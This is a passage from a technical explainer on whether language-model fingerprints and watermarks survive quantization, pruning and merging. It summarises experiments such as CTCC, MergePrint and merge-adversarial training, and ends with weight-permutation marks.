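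For an owner who can collect several hundred replies from a suspect model, the loss hardly matters.

### Fingerprints after compression

Fingerprints with fixed answers also survive quantization well. *CTCC* (2025), another paper from Zhenhua Xu's group, proposes a fingerprint that responds to a contradiction between two messages in a conversation. For example, a user says they don't like drinking water and later mentions drinking three bottles that day. The researchers compared this fingerprint with Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. At both 8 and 4 bits, Instructional Fingerprinting kept all its answers and the new fingerprint kept at least 99%. Chain & Hash kept at least 90%, except on Llama 3 at 4 bits, where it kept 70%.

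Structured pruning did far more damage. The team pruned Llama 2 with LLM-Pruner, choosing the weights to remove either at random or by the Taylor method, which uses gradients to estimate how much each group of weights matters. The table gives fingerprint success rates.

| Pruning of Llama 2 7B | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash | CTCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10% | 37.5% | 60% | 97% |
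| Random, 20% | 0% | 30% | 91% |
| Taylor, 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Taylor, 20% | 0% | 70% | 65% |

Chain & Hash, which used natural questions, lasted better here than Instructional Fingerprinting, which used random strings, although random strings usually survive fine-tuning better. One possible reason is that pruning guided by sample texts preserves the model's behaviour on similar texts, and a plain English question is more like those texts than a random string is. This fits the wider gap between the two fingerprints under Taylor pruning. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Chain & Hash also did better under random pruning, which ignores sample texts. The tests also used few prompts, so the 37.5% is three out of eight and the 60% is six out of ten.

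Pruning at 20% raised the model's perplexity on a standard collection of English text from 48 to 66 with the Taylor method and to 73 with random removal. A user would probably fine-tune the pruned model to repair it, so the fingerprint would have to survive fine-tuning as well.

In *Fingerprint Vector*, Xu and colleagues used the same tool at the same 20% rates, but on the derived model WizardMath instead of Llama 2 itself, and found no significant drop in fingerprint success. The success rate of their rare-token fingerprint collapsed after fine-tuning but stayed high after pruning. They concluded that pruning harms fingerprints less than fine-tuning or merging does, but the *CTCC* results for Instructional Fingerprinting suggest that this does not always hold.

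*MergePrint* (2024) compared removing weights at random with removing the smallest weights on fingerprinted copies of WizardMath. Random pruning erased every type of fingerprint at a lower sparsity, and it also tends to harm the model more.

*VertMark* (Cheng, Kong and colleagues, 2026) plants a signal in models specialised for medicine, finance or law by overwriting the embedding of a rare word with a slightly altered copy of the embedding of a common word from the field. The owner later checks whether a suspect model treats the two words alike. Removing a small share of the model's weights, smallest first, did little harm to this signal or to most of the others tested, except that of a rival method, PTLayer, on a finance model. Quantization to 4 bits weakened verification but made the model worse at its work, which gives users a reason to avoid quantizing this far.

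### How merging treats a small planted change

Merging makes no attempt to reproduce the marked model. Let θ₀ be the original unmarked weights, τ the change that planted the signal, and δ the change that turned the original into the partner model. The marked model is then θ₀ + τ and the partner is θ₀ + δ. A linear merge with merge weight α gives

θ_merged = α(θ₀ + τ) + (1 − α)(θ₀ + δ) = θ₀ + ατ + (1 − α)δ.

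Both models contain θ₀, so it survives in full, but the planted change shrinks to a fraction α of its size.

For an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the original model prefers some other token to a fingerprint's planted answer by 6 logits, and that planting adds 15 logits to the answer. The marked model then prefers the answer by 9. If the partner treats the secret prompt as the original does, and logits change in proportion to the weights, the answer's lead after the merge is

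−6 + 15α.

The answer is the more probable of the two tokens only if α is above 0.4. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the answer has a probability of 82% at α = 0.5 and 18% at α = 0.3. Software that always picks the most probable token would give the answer every time at 0.5 and never at 0.3. If the software samples instead, an owner can still find the answer at 0.3 by repeating the question.

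The more strongly the developer plants the answer, the more dilution it can survive. If planting had added only 8 logits, the answer would still lead by 2 logits in the marked model. Software that picks the top token would return it every time, so the fingerprint success rate before the merge would still be 100%, but the answer would survive the merge only if α were above 0.75. An answer of several tokens survives only if every one of them remains the top token at its position.

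The α needed also depends on the partner model. A partner trained on similar questions might score the other token 12 logits higher instead of 6. The lead would then be 9α − 12(1 − α), which is positive only if α exceeds 0.57.

When a marked model is merged repeatedly with unmarked models, its shares multiply, so two merges at α = 0.5 leave it with a share of 0.25. In the first version of the example, the answer would survive one such merge but not two.

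SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line:

θ_merged = [sin(αΩ) / sin Ω] θ_marked + [sin((1 − α)Ω) / sin Ω] θ_partner,

where Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights. For closely related models the angle is small and the result is almost the same as a linear merge. At an angle of 20°, an equal merge multiplies each model by 0.508 instead of 0.5.

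Task arithmetic subtracts a common base from each model, which leaves a "task vector" of changes for each one. It then adds scaled copies of these vectors to the base:

θ_merged = θ₀ + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂.

If the scales γ₁ and γ₂ add up to 1, the method is equivalent to a linear merge. A user can instead set both to 1, which keeps the planted change at full strength. If the user takes the developer's marked release as the base, the signal is part of the base, so the method never scales it down.

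TIES adds steps to deal with conflicts between models. It first keeps only the largest entries of each task vector, for example the top 20%, and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the scaled changes from all the models to decide whether the merged change should be positive or negative. Finally, it takes a weighted average of only the changes with that sign.

Suppose planting the signal changed one weight by +0.004 and this change survived the trimming. If the partner has no remaining change at that weight, TIES averages only the marked model's change and keeps the full +0.004, whether α is 0.9 or 0.1. If the partner's change there is −0.010, an equal merge adds +0.002 and −0.005. The sum is negative, so TIES discards the planted change. At α = 0.8 the sum is +0.0032 − 0.0020, which is positive, so TIES keeps the planted change. If each model keeps a fifth of its changes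 in unrelated places, the partner has no remaining change at four-fifths of the weights where planted changes survive. A signal that depends on a few large weight changes can therefore survive TIES at almost any α, but one that needs many small changes may lose them in the trimming even if α is high.

DARE ("drop and rescale") prepares task vectors for either of these methods. It sets each change to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.9, a planted change of 0.003 has a 90% chance of becoming zero and a 10% chance of becoming 0.03, so its average is still 0.003. As with rounding, this adds some noise to the signal but preserves its average strength.

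### Text watermarks merged with the unmarked original

Gloaguen and colleagues used SLERP to merge each watermarked Llama 2 7B with the original model. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Merge weight α | Distilled KGW | Distilled KGW, selected weights | Distilled KTH | GaussMark | Unremovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merge) | 99% | 99% | 81% | 99% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 98% | 52% | 97% | 98% |
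| 0.7 | 82% | 83% | 18% | 82% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 59% | 15% | 68% | 93% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 34% | 11% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 9% | 9% | 10% | 35% |

Simple dilution accounts well for GaussMark's decline. If the scores of marked texts have a standard deviation of 1, a detection rate of 99% at this threshold implies an average score of about 3.97. If each merge multiplies that average by α, the detection rates should be 97%, 87%, 63%, 33% and 11%, close to the measured 97%, 82%, 68%, 33% and 10%.

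The same calculation predicts 63% for distilled KGW at α = 0.5 and 33% at α = 0.3, but the measured rates were 50% and 17%. Distillation changes weights throughout the model, whereas GaussMark changes a single matrix. If part of a watermark depends on the combined effect of changes in two layers, halving both changes leaves only a quarter of that part. This may be why distilled KGW did somewhat better when it used only selected weights. Gloaguen and colleagues also suggest that concentrating the watermark in fewer weights helps.

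Unremovable lasted longest, in part because of how SLERP handles its biases. The original model has no such biases, so merging treats them as zeros. A list of zeros has no direction, so the researchers set the angle to 90°. The marked biases then shrink by a factor of

sin(απ/2),

which is 0.71 at α = 0.5, 0.45 at 0.3 and 0.16 at 0.1. The detection rates at these settings were 93%, 83% and 35%. A linear merge would have shrunk the biases to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 of their size, so Unremovable would probably have done worse. Both calculations assume that the merging software keeps a layer that one of the models lacks.

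Zhao and colleagues tested MarkTune under a single merge, at α = 0.5. Detection fell from 96.4% to 58.4% at a 1% false-positive rate. Under the same assumption about the spread of scores, detection after merging would be about 81% at a 5% rate, higher than GaussMark's 68%. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but MarkTune's losses under quantization do not seem to carry over to merging.

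### Fingerprints merged with other models

*Have You Merged My Model?* (2024), which describes itself as the first study of how merging affects protections such as fingerprints and watermarks, tested plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE. The fingerprint still succeeded more than half the time and survived better than the watermark. Later results vary much more.

*CTCC* reports the most detailed figures, from merging fingerprinted copies of Llama 2 7B with WizardMath. The table gives fingerprint success rates after merging with task arithmetic. The last two columns are for the same fingerprint, planted with LoRA in one and with full fine-tuning in the other.

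| Merge weight α | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash | CTCC, LoRA | CTCC, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 80% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 60% | 67% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 10% | 7% | 81% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |

Each fingerprint holds steady and then fails over a narrow range of α, consistent with the logit example. The two CTCC columns also support the point about deep planting. Both versions worked perfectly before the merge, but at α = 0.3 the fully trained version kept 81% of its answers and the LoRA version only 7%. Adding DARE to task arithmetic changed most results by a few points at most, as expected given that DARE leaves the average unchanged.

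TIES gave very different results from task arithmetic. At α = 0.1, the LoRA version of CTCC still had a success rate of 96%, compared with 0% under task arithmetic. Chain & Hash failed completely at every α, and Instructional Fingerprinting kept one answer in eight at α = 0.9 and none below that. The merge weight made little difference for any of the three. This is what one would expect if trimming removes small changes that some fingerprints need, while the large changes that remain mostly have no competing changes from the other model.

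Other papers from the same group rank Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash differently.

| Paper | Marked model and partner | Merge methods | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain & Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNF | Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version | Task arithmetic, TIES | Much more durable than Chain & Hash | Largely gone by α = 0.5 (task arithmetic) or 0.6 (TIES) |
| KinGuard | Llama 2 7B and WizardMath | Task arithmetic, TIES, both with and without DARE | Rapidly erased | Rapidly erased |
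| CTCC | Llama 2 7B and WizardMath | Task arithmetic, TIES, both with and without DARE | Gone by α = 0.6 (task arithmetic) | Still 60% at α = 0.4 (task arithmetic), 0% (TIES) |

In the EverTracer experiments, Xu and colleagues also found that Instructional Fingerprinting was more robust than Chain & Hash, which was already much weaker at α = 0.7.

The choice of merging partner may explain part of the disagreement. In the DNF tests, Xu and colleagues merged the marked model with one trained to follow ordinary instructions. That model is likely to have learned strong answers to the plain English questions used by Chain & Hash, so the marked model needs a larger share of the merge for its planted answers to survive. It is less likely to have learned anything about random strings. WizardMath specialises in mathematics, so it may interfere less with answers to general questions.

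The training that planted the fingerprints also differed, with 30 passes through the data in DNF and 12 in CTCC. Each paper used the same settings for the rival methods as for its own. The longer training may have planted Instructional Fingerprinting more deeply in Mistral. It does not explain why Chain & Hash did worse in Mistral than in Llama 2, which suggests that the merging partner or the model was responsible.

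Neither difference explains the contrast between KinGuard and CTCC, because both used the same pair of models and merge methods. Xu and colleagues describe both older fingerprints as rapidly erased in the KinGuard tests, whereas the *CTCC* figures show Chain & Hash surviving task arithmetic fairly well. *CTCC* nevertheless calls Chain & Hash the most fragile method, ineffective even at α = 0.8, which its figures support for TIES but not for task arithmetic. The columns do not appear to be swapped, because the rates for Instructional Fingerprinting move in steps of 12.5 points, as eight prompts would produce, and those for Chain & Hash in steps of 10. A ranking of these two fingerprints therefore means little unless the partner model and merge method are stated.

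The same fingerprint can survive merging in one model and almost disappear in another. DNF tested its Shakespearean version in three model families, merging each with a different partner. With TIES at α = 0.1, 4% of the fingerprint's answers survived in Mistral, 8% in Llama 3 and 100% in Falcon3. Under task arithmetic, none survived in any of the three by α = 0.2. KinGuard's signal, the invented family stories, stayed close to 100% under all the methods tested, though its score does not count exact answers.

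### When both parents carry the mark

All the merges above use an unmarked partner. Now suppose that both models come from the same marked release. If a and b are the changes that fine-tuning made to each of them, a linear merge gives

α(θ₀ + τ + a) + (1 − α)(θ₀ + τ + b) = θ₀ + τ + αa + (1 − α)b.

The planted change τ survives in full. The merge dilutes the fine-tuning instead, including whatever part of it had weakened the signal.

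Fine-tuning may already have weakened a watermark before the models are merged. Scharff and colleagues fine-tuned watermarked copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on German, mathematics or French. At a 1% false-positive rate, detection fell on average from about 98% to 15–25% in the domain of the new training and 28–40% outside it. They then merged the German and mathematics copies using linear merging, SLERP and TIES. With distilled KGW, their baseline for comparison with a watermark trained to survive merging, the merged model was not reliably easier to detect than its more detectable parent.

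The formula suggests why. If the watermark's strength changes in proportion to the weights, the merged model's watermark on any kind of text is an average of its parents', so its strength falls between theirs. Scharff and colleagues also merged the marked model with the unmarked original and found this to be the harsher test in most cases when the shares were equivalent. The rates Gloaguen and colleagues measured are therefore pessimistic for merges within a marked family, unless fine-tuning has already removed most of the signal.

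In the running example, this could make the watermark easier to find. If the company's mathematics model also descends from the developer's release, it has probably kept more of the watermark in German than the company's German model has, because it was never trained on German text. Merging the two would then strengthen the watermark in German replies, and storing the result at 4 bits would probably remove little of it.

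## Training a signal to survive merging

The company in the running example might instead merge its German model with a mathematics model that never carried the developer's signal. The developer cannot prepare for that specific mathematics model, which may not exist yet when the developer publishes its own. But during training, the developer can simulate a merge with another model it chooses. At each step it computes the merged weights, measures how well the signal works in the merged model, and adjusts its own model's weights to make the signal work better there.

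The easiest partner to use is the unmarked base model. A merge with it gives

θ_merged = θ₀ + α(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ stands for the base weights and θ for the weights in training. This reproduces the dilution that a linear merge with an unmarked partner causes, but it leaves out any interference from the partner's own changes.

Interference between merged models could affect whether a planted signal survives. Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Watch Where You Linearize*, studied how adding one fine-tuned model's weight changes alters another model's outputs, mostly in image classifiers. Estimates of this effect made at the shared base model were nearly unrelated to the real effect, with an average cosine of 0.12, while estimates made at the model receiving the changes had a cosine of 0.95. A planted change could likewise have one effect near the base, where the developer trains it, and another in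 a merge that a partner model dominates. The problem may be smaller for a secret prompt, because Hidekel and Raviv looked at outputs on the receiving model's own task, and a secret prompt has little to do with the partner's task.

In *LoRAGuard*, Lv, Xiahou and colleagues (2025) train with more varied merging partners. They mark a LoRA adapter, which users often add to a model alongside other adapters. Adding adapters does not average them, so the planted change keeps its full size and the main danger is interference from the other adapters, which training with the bare base model could not simulate. During training, they add unrelated "shadow" adapters, which they download or fill with random numbers, and switch each one on or off at random so that the mark doesn't come to depend on any of them. They report nearly 100% verification success on Flan-T5-large, a language model, and Stable Diffusion,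 an image generator.

The two main methods for merged language models both train the signal using only the base model, so tests that merge in other real models are needed to show whether training against dilution is enough.

### A fingerprint that works at a tenth of its strength

*MergePrint*, which Shojiro Yamabe and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2025, plants a fingerprint this way. In their experiments, the owner has fine-tuned a public model, so θ − θ₀ contains both that fine-tuning and the fingerprint. The owner chooses a common word such as "transformer" as the answer y and then works in two steps.

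First the owner leaves the weights alone and searches for a prompt x that already makes the answer fairly likely in a simulated merge:

x* = argmin over x of [ℓ(θ₀ + 0.3(θ − θ₀), x, y) − λℓ(θ₀, x, y)],

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y | x). The second term favours prompts that do not draw the answer from the base model, since those might also work on unrelated models and lead to false claims. The search starts from a random string of 32 tokens. It uses the gradient to find promising substitutes for single tokens, tries a batch of them and keeps the one that lowers the loss most. Other researchers had developed this technique, called greedy coordinate gradient, to find prompts that get past a chatbot's safety training.

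The owner then fixes the prompt and trains the weights:

θ_marked = argmin over θ of ℓ(θ₀ + 0.1(θ − θ₀), x*, y).

The loss falls only if the answer becomes likely with a tenth of the model's changes in place.

Searching for a better prompt reduces how much training has to change the weights, which also limits the harm to the model. In the earlier logit illustration, another token scored 6 logits higher than the planted answer in the original model. At α = 0.1, only a tenth of the planted lift remains, so training would have to lift the answer by more than 60 logits in the marked model. If a better prompt narrows the gap to 1 logit, a lift of just over 10 is enough. On WizardMath, the second step took only 18 weight updates.

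If the owner narrows the gap too far, the base model will give the answer too. The formula's second term does little to prevent this, because Yamabe and colleagues set λ to 0.001. A substitution that lowers the first loss by 0.1 counts as an improvement even if it lowers the base model's loss by 90. A stopping rule is more effective, ending the search once the base model's loss falls below 3.5. For a one-token answer, a loss of 3.5 means a probability of about 3%. If the most likely rival token has a probability of 8%, the answer trails it by 1 logit, as in the example. If one rival takes nearly all the remaining probability, the answer trails by about 3.5 logits, and the lift has to exceed 35.

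These calculations assume that logits change in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true. Hidekel and Raviv compared straight-line estimates of the change in outputs with the real change. The cosine similarity between them was 0.90 to 0.98 a fifth of the way to a complete merge, but only 0.67 to 0.79 at the complete merge. The illustration therefore helps explain why a small gap helps, but it doesn't show how many logits a real model needs. The training does not depend on this approximation, because the loss is computed from the simulated merge itself.

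### Survival in real merges

Yamabe and colleagues tested the fingerprint by sending the secret prompt many times, sampling the replies at a temperature of 0.7 and counting those that began with the answer. They merged marked models with other real fine-tuned models. WizardMath and Llama 2 Chat descend from Llama 2 7B, while Abel, a mathematics model, and Shisa, a Japanese model, belong to the Mistral family. In the table, the marked model is listed first in each pair, and α is its share of the merge.

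| Fingerprint and models | Merge method | α = 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting, WizardMath with Llama 2 Chat | Task arithmetic | 0% | 0% | 8% | 97% | 100% |
| MergePrint, WizardMath with Llama 2 Chat | Task arithmetic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MergePrint, Llama 2 Chat with WizardMath | Task arithmetic | 86% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
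| MergePrint, Abel with Shisa | Task arithmetic | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MergePrint, Abel with Shisa | TIES | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MergePrint, Shisa with Abel | Task arithmetic or TIES | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Training against the base model alone was thus enough for most real merge partners. The middle of the table matters most in practice. At α = 0.5, the merge of WizardMath and Llama 2 Chat still solved 38–39% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 41% for WizardMath. A company could therefore remove the older fingerprint and keep nearly all of WizardMath's mathematical skill. At α = 0.1, the merged model solved only 26%, not much more than the 22% of Llama 2 Chat alone, so few people would have a reason to use such a small share of WizardMath.

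The second training step needs a low α. When Yamabe and colleagues trained with a larger α, the fingerprint became vulnerable to merges in which the marked model had a small share.

A merged model can carry more than one fingerprint. The team gave WizardMath a fingerprint with the answer "transformer" and Llama 2 Chat one with the answer "pikachu", then merged both with an unmarked third model, Vicuna. Each fingerprint's prompt returned its own answer at least 93% of the time, even when that model's share of the merge was 10%. In another test, the team merged the marked WizardMath with up to six other descendants of Llama 2 in equal shares. The fingerprint survived in merges of up to six models, but with seven, when each model's share was about 14%, it disappeared under TIES.

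That seventh model was Swallow, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on Japanese. The other failure, with Abel, also occurred under TIES and with a Japanese partner. Retraining a model for another language probably changes its weights by larger amounts, so it would more often determine the direction TIES chooses by vote for each weight's change. But this does not explain why Abel's fingerprint survived at α = 0.1 and failed at 0.9, because neither voting nor dilution should do more damage as the marked model's share grows.

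Yamabe and colleagues point out that the TIES merge also failed at its purpose. With Abel at a share of 0.9, the merged model solved only 3% of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, too few to be useful. They conclude that losing the fingerprint is harmless because it tends to happen when the merged model also loses the skills of the owner's model. Their results for Shisa don't fit that explanation. With Shisa at a share of 0.1 under task arithmetic, the merged model answered only 15% of the questions in a Japanese quiz, compared with 77% at a share of 0.9, yet it gave the secret answer every time. The cause of the TIES failures remains unclear, and an owner can't assume that this fingerprint will always survive a TIES merge.

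### Other changes, and what the fingerprint can prove

Training against merges also helped the fingerprint survive changes that the training did not simulate. After three passes of fine-tuning on Alpaca's 52,000 instructions, the marked WizardMath still gave the planted answer every time, while the success rate of Instructional Fingerprinting fell to 34%. Quantization to 8 bits did not harm the fingerprint. Its success rate stayed at 100% when Yamabe and colleagues removed up to half of the weights, smallest first, but fell to 0% when they removed 60%.

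The likely reason is that if an answer ranks first with only a tenth of the planted change, it has a large lead over its rivals in the unmerged model. This lead also protects the answer from a user's sampling settings. In an equal merge with Llama 2 Chat, the answer appeared every time at temperatures up to 2, well above what most services use, and 87% of the time at 3.

Short, ordinary answers lasted best. In equal merges, single words in any language worked every time, ten-word sentences 66% of the time and twenty-digit numbers 53%. Random strings of letters and digits never worked. A long answer has more points at which another token can become more likely than the planted one, and the original model gives random strings such low probability that training can hardly plant them.

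A single common word is still weak evidence, although an accidental match looks unlikely because none of the seven other models the team tested ever gave the secret answer. A dishonest claim is a greater risk. TRAP, one of the rival methods in the same experiments, searches for a prompt that makes an unmodified model produce a chosen four-digit number. Anyone who downloads a published model can do the same and present the result as a fingerprint, so the owner again needs to register the prompt and answer before release.

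More fingerprints would strengthen the evidence. When one copy of WizardMath carried 20 fingerprints, 17 had a success rate of 96% or more after an equal merge, one fell to 17% and two failed completely. *FPEdit* (2025) cites the lower retention of multiple fingerprints as a practical limit of MergePrint. It based its comparison only on MergePrint's published description, because neither the code nor the marked models were public at the time.

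The prompts are also conspicuous. The published example mixes English words with fragments of other scripts, which a perplexity filter would probably catch. The prompts must reach the model nearly intact. Replacing 5% of the characters at random cut the success rate to 46%, and replacing 20% cut it to zero. A service that strips unusual characters from customers' messages could accidentally defeat the check.

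### Distilling a watermark through a simulated merge

A text watermark avoids conspicuous prompts, but merging weakens the usual kind badly. Scharff and colleagues adapt distilled KGW with a method they call merge-adversarial training, or MAT. In ordinary distillation the student itself has to match the watermarked teacher, but here a diluted version of the student has to match it. Each training step runs as follows:

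1. Take a batch of text and compute the teacher's boosted probabilities for every position.
2. Draw a merge weight α at random, with every value from 0.1 to 1 equally likely.
3. Compute the merged weights θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀.
4. Add up the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and those of the merged model:
   L(θ) = Σₜ KL( p_marked(· | x_<t) ‖ p_θM(· | x_<t) ).
5. Adjust θ to reduce this loss, and leave θ₀ unchanged.

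After the last step, the developer publishes θ. The merged models served only to compute the loss.

The loss sets the same target watermark at every α. If logits changed in proportion to α, no set of weights could meet that target, because a change that boosts green tokens by 2 logits in an equal merge would boost them by 4 in the unmerged model. Training would instead produce a compromise, with a watermark that is too strong in the unmerged model and too weak when α is small.

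Scharff and colleagues also applied MAT to two watermarks based on random scores, KTH and AAR, in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table gives detection rates on English text at a 1% false-positive rate, before and after an equal-weight merge with the unmarked model.

| Watermark | Standard distillation, before merge | Standard distillation, after merge | MAT, before merge | MAT, after merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
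| AAR | 88% | 7% | 85% | 88% |
| KTH | 90% | 2% | 89% | 87% |

With MAT, the watermark was about as easy to detect at half strength as at full strength. A detection rate of 85% could still rise, so this similarity is not just a ceiling effect. Training seems to have produced weights whose effect levels off as α increases instead of growing in proportion to it.

Drawing α at random during training worked better than fixing it at 0.3. In trials on Llama 3.2 1B, the fixed version did worse at every share the researchers tested, including 0.3 itself. At α = 0.5, its detection rate was 40%, compared with 60% for the random version, and the text it produced before merging was noticeably less fluent. MergePrint can use a fixed value because its chosen answer only has to be more likely than the alternatives, and a wider margin in the unmerged model does no harm. A text watermark, however, has an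 intended strength, and exceeding it distorts everything the model writes.

Each step needs an extra copy of the weights and a merge, so training takes more compute. For the 8-billion-weight model, MAT used about 48 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for standard distillation.

### Merging two models from one marked release

The main tests used distilled KGW in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The training text was 30% English, 30% German, 30% mathematics and 10% code, so the watermark was present in every kind of text the team later tested. Before any changes to the model, detection was 96% to 99% with both standard distillation and MAT, so MAT's later advantage does not come from a stronger starting signal.

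The difference appeared when Scharff and colleagues merged the German and mathematics models described earlier. Their merge is close to the running example if the company's mathematics model also descends from the developer's release. The table gives detection rates, at a 1% false-positive rate, after merging the models in equal proportions with SLERP.

| Text tested | Standard: German model | Standard: maths model | Standard: merged | MAT: German model | MAT: maths model | MAT: merged |
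|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35% | 35% | 35% | 34% | 36% | 47% |
| German | 14% | 41% | 22% | 17% | 40% | 70% |
| Mathematics | 25% | 21% | 8% | 29% | 24% | 53% |

With standard distillation, the merged model's rate in German falls between those of its parents, as simple averaging predicts. In mathematics it falls below both, which averaging alone does not explain. With MAT, the merged model is easier to detect than either parent in all three kinds of text. For the developer in the example, 500 German replies would yield about 350 flags instead of 110, compared with about 5 from an unrelated model.

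A merged model can carry a stronger watermark than either of its parents, possibly because merging brings the weights closer to the marked release. Suppose training one parent on German and the other on mathematics moved each parent's weights 10 units from the release, in unrelated directions. The midpoint between the two models is then only about 7 units from the release. A watermark that tolerates 8 units of movement would be weak in both parents but strong in the merge. MAT trains the watermark to tolerate movement towards the base model, and this tolerance may partly extend to other directions.

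MAT simulates only linear merges, but it also improved detection with the other merging methods. In equal merges, detection in German was 73% with linear merging and 78% with TIES. In mathematics, it was 42% with linear merging and 33% with TIES. Across the SLERP tests, MAT raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51.

The TIES result needs some caution because it tests only part of the method. Scharff and colleagues started from one parent, kept the larger half of its differences from the other parent, and added a scaled copy of them. TIES normally merges several models into a common base and uses a vote to settle conflicting directions, but a single set of differences has no such conflicts. The test is also milder than the seven-model merge that erased MergePrint's fingerprint.

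Both kinds of distillation did better in merges of a fine-tuned model with the marked release it came from than in merges of two fine-tuned models, because the release contributes its undamaged watermark. MAT still helped, especially in the subject of the fine-tuning, where the watermark had been damaged most.

The researchers also tested repeated merges like those behind BgGPT. In one chain, they merged the combined German and mathematics model with a third model fine-tuned on French, and MAT kept its advantage in every kind of text. In another, they merged a fine-tuned model with the marked release in equal shares, then merged the result with another fine-tuned model. Under TIES, with equal shares in the second merge, detection was 32% in English, 10% in German and 6% in mathematics with standard distillation, and 42%, 40% and 35% with MAT.

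### The unmarked base as a worst case

Testing such chains takes a lot of work because it requires fine-tuning every model in them. Scharff and colleagues therefore asked whether a single merge with the unmarked base could serve as a pessimistic substitute. They matched the two tests by the share of the final weights that comes directly from the marked release. For example, they compared two successive merges at 0.5 with a single merge of the release and the unmarked base at α = 0.25.

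Under SLERP, with final shares from 0.05 to 0.45, the merge with the unmarked base gave the lower detection rate in 93% of settings. This makes sense because the fine-tuned models in the chain still carry some of the watermark. The exceptions were all in mathematics. Scharff and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics made the model's mathematical wording so predictable that it left little room for a watermark, even less than in the unmarked base.

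Under TIES, a developer who ran only the quick test, a merge with the unmarked base, would badly overestimate how long the watermark lasts. With standard distillation, detection after this merge was 80% in English, 82% in German and 70% in mathematics, compared with 32%, 10% and 6% after the repeated merge.

Under TIES, the watermark is also harder to detect after merging with unmarked models that other people have fine-tuned than after merging with the unmarked base. The team merged the marked release with three such models, FuseChat, OpenMath and Tulu. Detection ranged from about 40% to 76% with standard distillation and from 70% to 86% with MAT, depending on the partner and the kind of text. In merges with the base, the ranges were 70–82% and 88–91%. Under linear merging and SLERP, MAT kept the watermark detectable at smaller shares of the marked model than standard distillation did with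 all three partners. Like the results for MergePrint, this suggests that training a signal to survive merging with the base helps it survive merging with many other models, even where tests on the base are a poor predictor of how much of the signal will remain.

### Damage from before the merge

MAT does little to protect the signal from fine-tuning itself. In the German and mathematics models, fine-tuning alone cut detection rates to between 14% and 41%, and MAT was never more than 4 percentage points ahead of standard distillation. If a company fine-tunes the model but never merges it, the developer still faces these low rates.

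The signal recovers only partly after a merge. The 47% in English in the table above is higher than in either parent but less than half of the original 98%. That is enough to trace a model from several hundred replies, but not to label individual texts reliably.

A developer could in principle simulate fine-tuning during training too, but this is harder because fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps on text the developer has not seen. A merge is a single weighted average, which the developer can calculate at every training step.

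Published tests cover few of the merges that people make. Tests of text watermarks cover only models with up to 8 billion weights, linear merging, SLERP and TIES, and chains of two or three merges. Scharff and colleagues did not test the combination of DARE and TIES, or methods that search automatically for the best merge recipe. MergePrint's tests included DARE and two other methods that trim or drop weight changes, but only on models with 7 billion weights.

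The gain from MAT also varies with the model. On Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, with the same settings as for Llama, MAT raised detection after a SLERP merge with the unmarked base from 58% to 78% at α = 0.7 and from 27% to 45% at α = 0.5. At α = 0.3, detection rose only from 9% to 14%. Detection of GaussMark fell from 89% to 34% in an equal SLERP merge with unmarked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. MAT cannot yet improve this result because the training would have to work through GaussMark's detector, which Scharff and colleagues leave to future research.

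## Marks read directly from the weights

Fingerprints and text watermarks have to change how a model behaves, because the owner looks for them in its replies. An owner who can inspect the suspect's weights needs no such change. It can hide a message in a feature of the weights that has no effect on the output, so later training has no reason to disturb it. (GaussMark also consists of altered weights, but its owner reads it from text.)

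### A message in the order of the units

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, build marks from invariants, which are changes to the weights that leave the output the same for every input. One of the simplest is to reorder the hidden units of a layer. Each hidden unit computes a value from the layer's inputs using its incoming weights. The layer then multiplies each value by an outgoing weight and adds up the products. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the owner can store the units in any order as long as each unit's incoming and outgoing weights move with it.

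Take a layer with two inputs, three hidden units and one output, and give it the input (2, 1).

| Hidden unit | Incoming weights | Value | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| B | (−1, 3) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | (2, −1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The output is 8 + 5 + 3 = 16. If the owner stores the units in the order C, A, B, the layer computes 3 + 8 + 5, which is still 16.

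Three units have six possible orders, and the owner can use four of them to encode two bits. Suppose the owner sends a customer the copy with the order CAB, which stands for the bits 11. The customer fine-tunes the model, and the incoming weights become (1.9, −0.8), (1.1, 0.1) and (−1.2, 2.9). To read the message, the owner arranges the original weights in each of the four orders and, for each one, adds up the squared differences from the customer's weights.

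| Order | Message | Sum of squared differences |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 00 | 39.72 |
| ACB | 01 | 3.52 |
| BAC | 10 | 48.32 |
| CAB | 11 | 0.12 |

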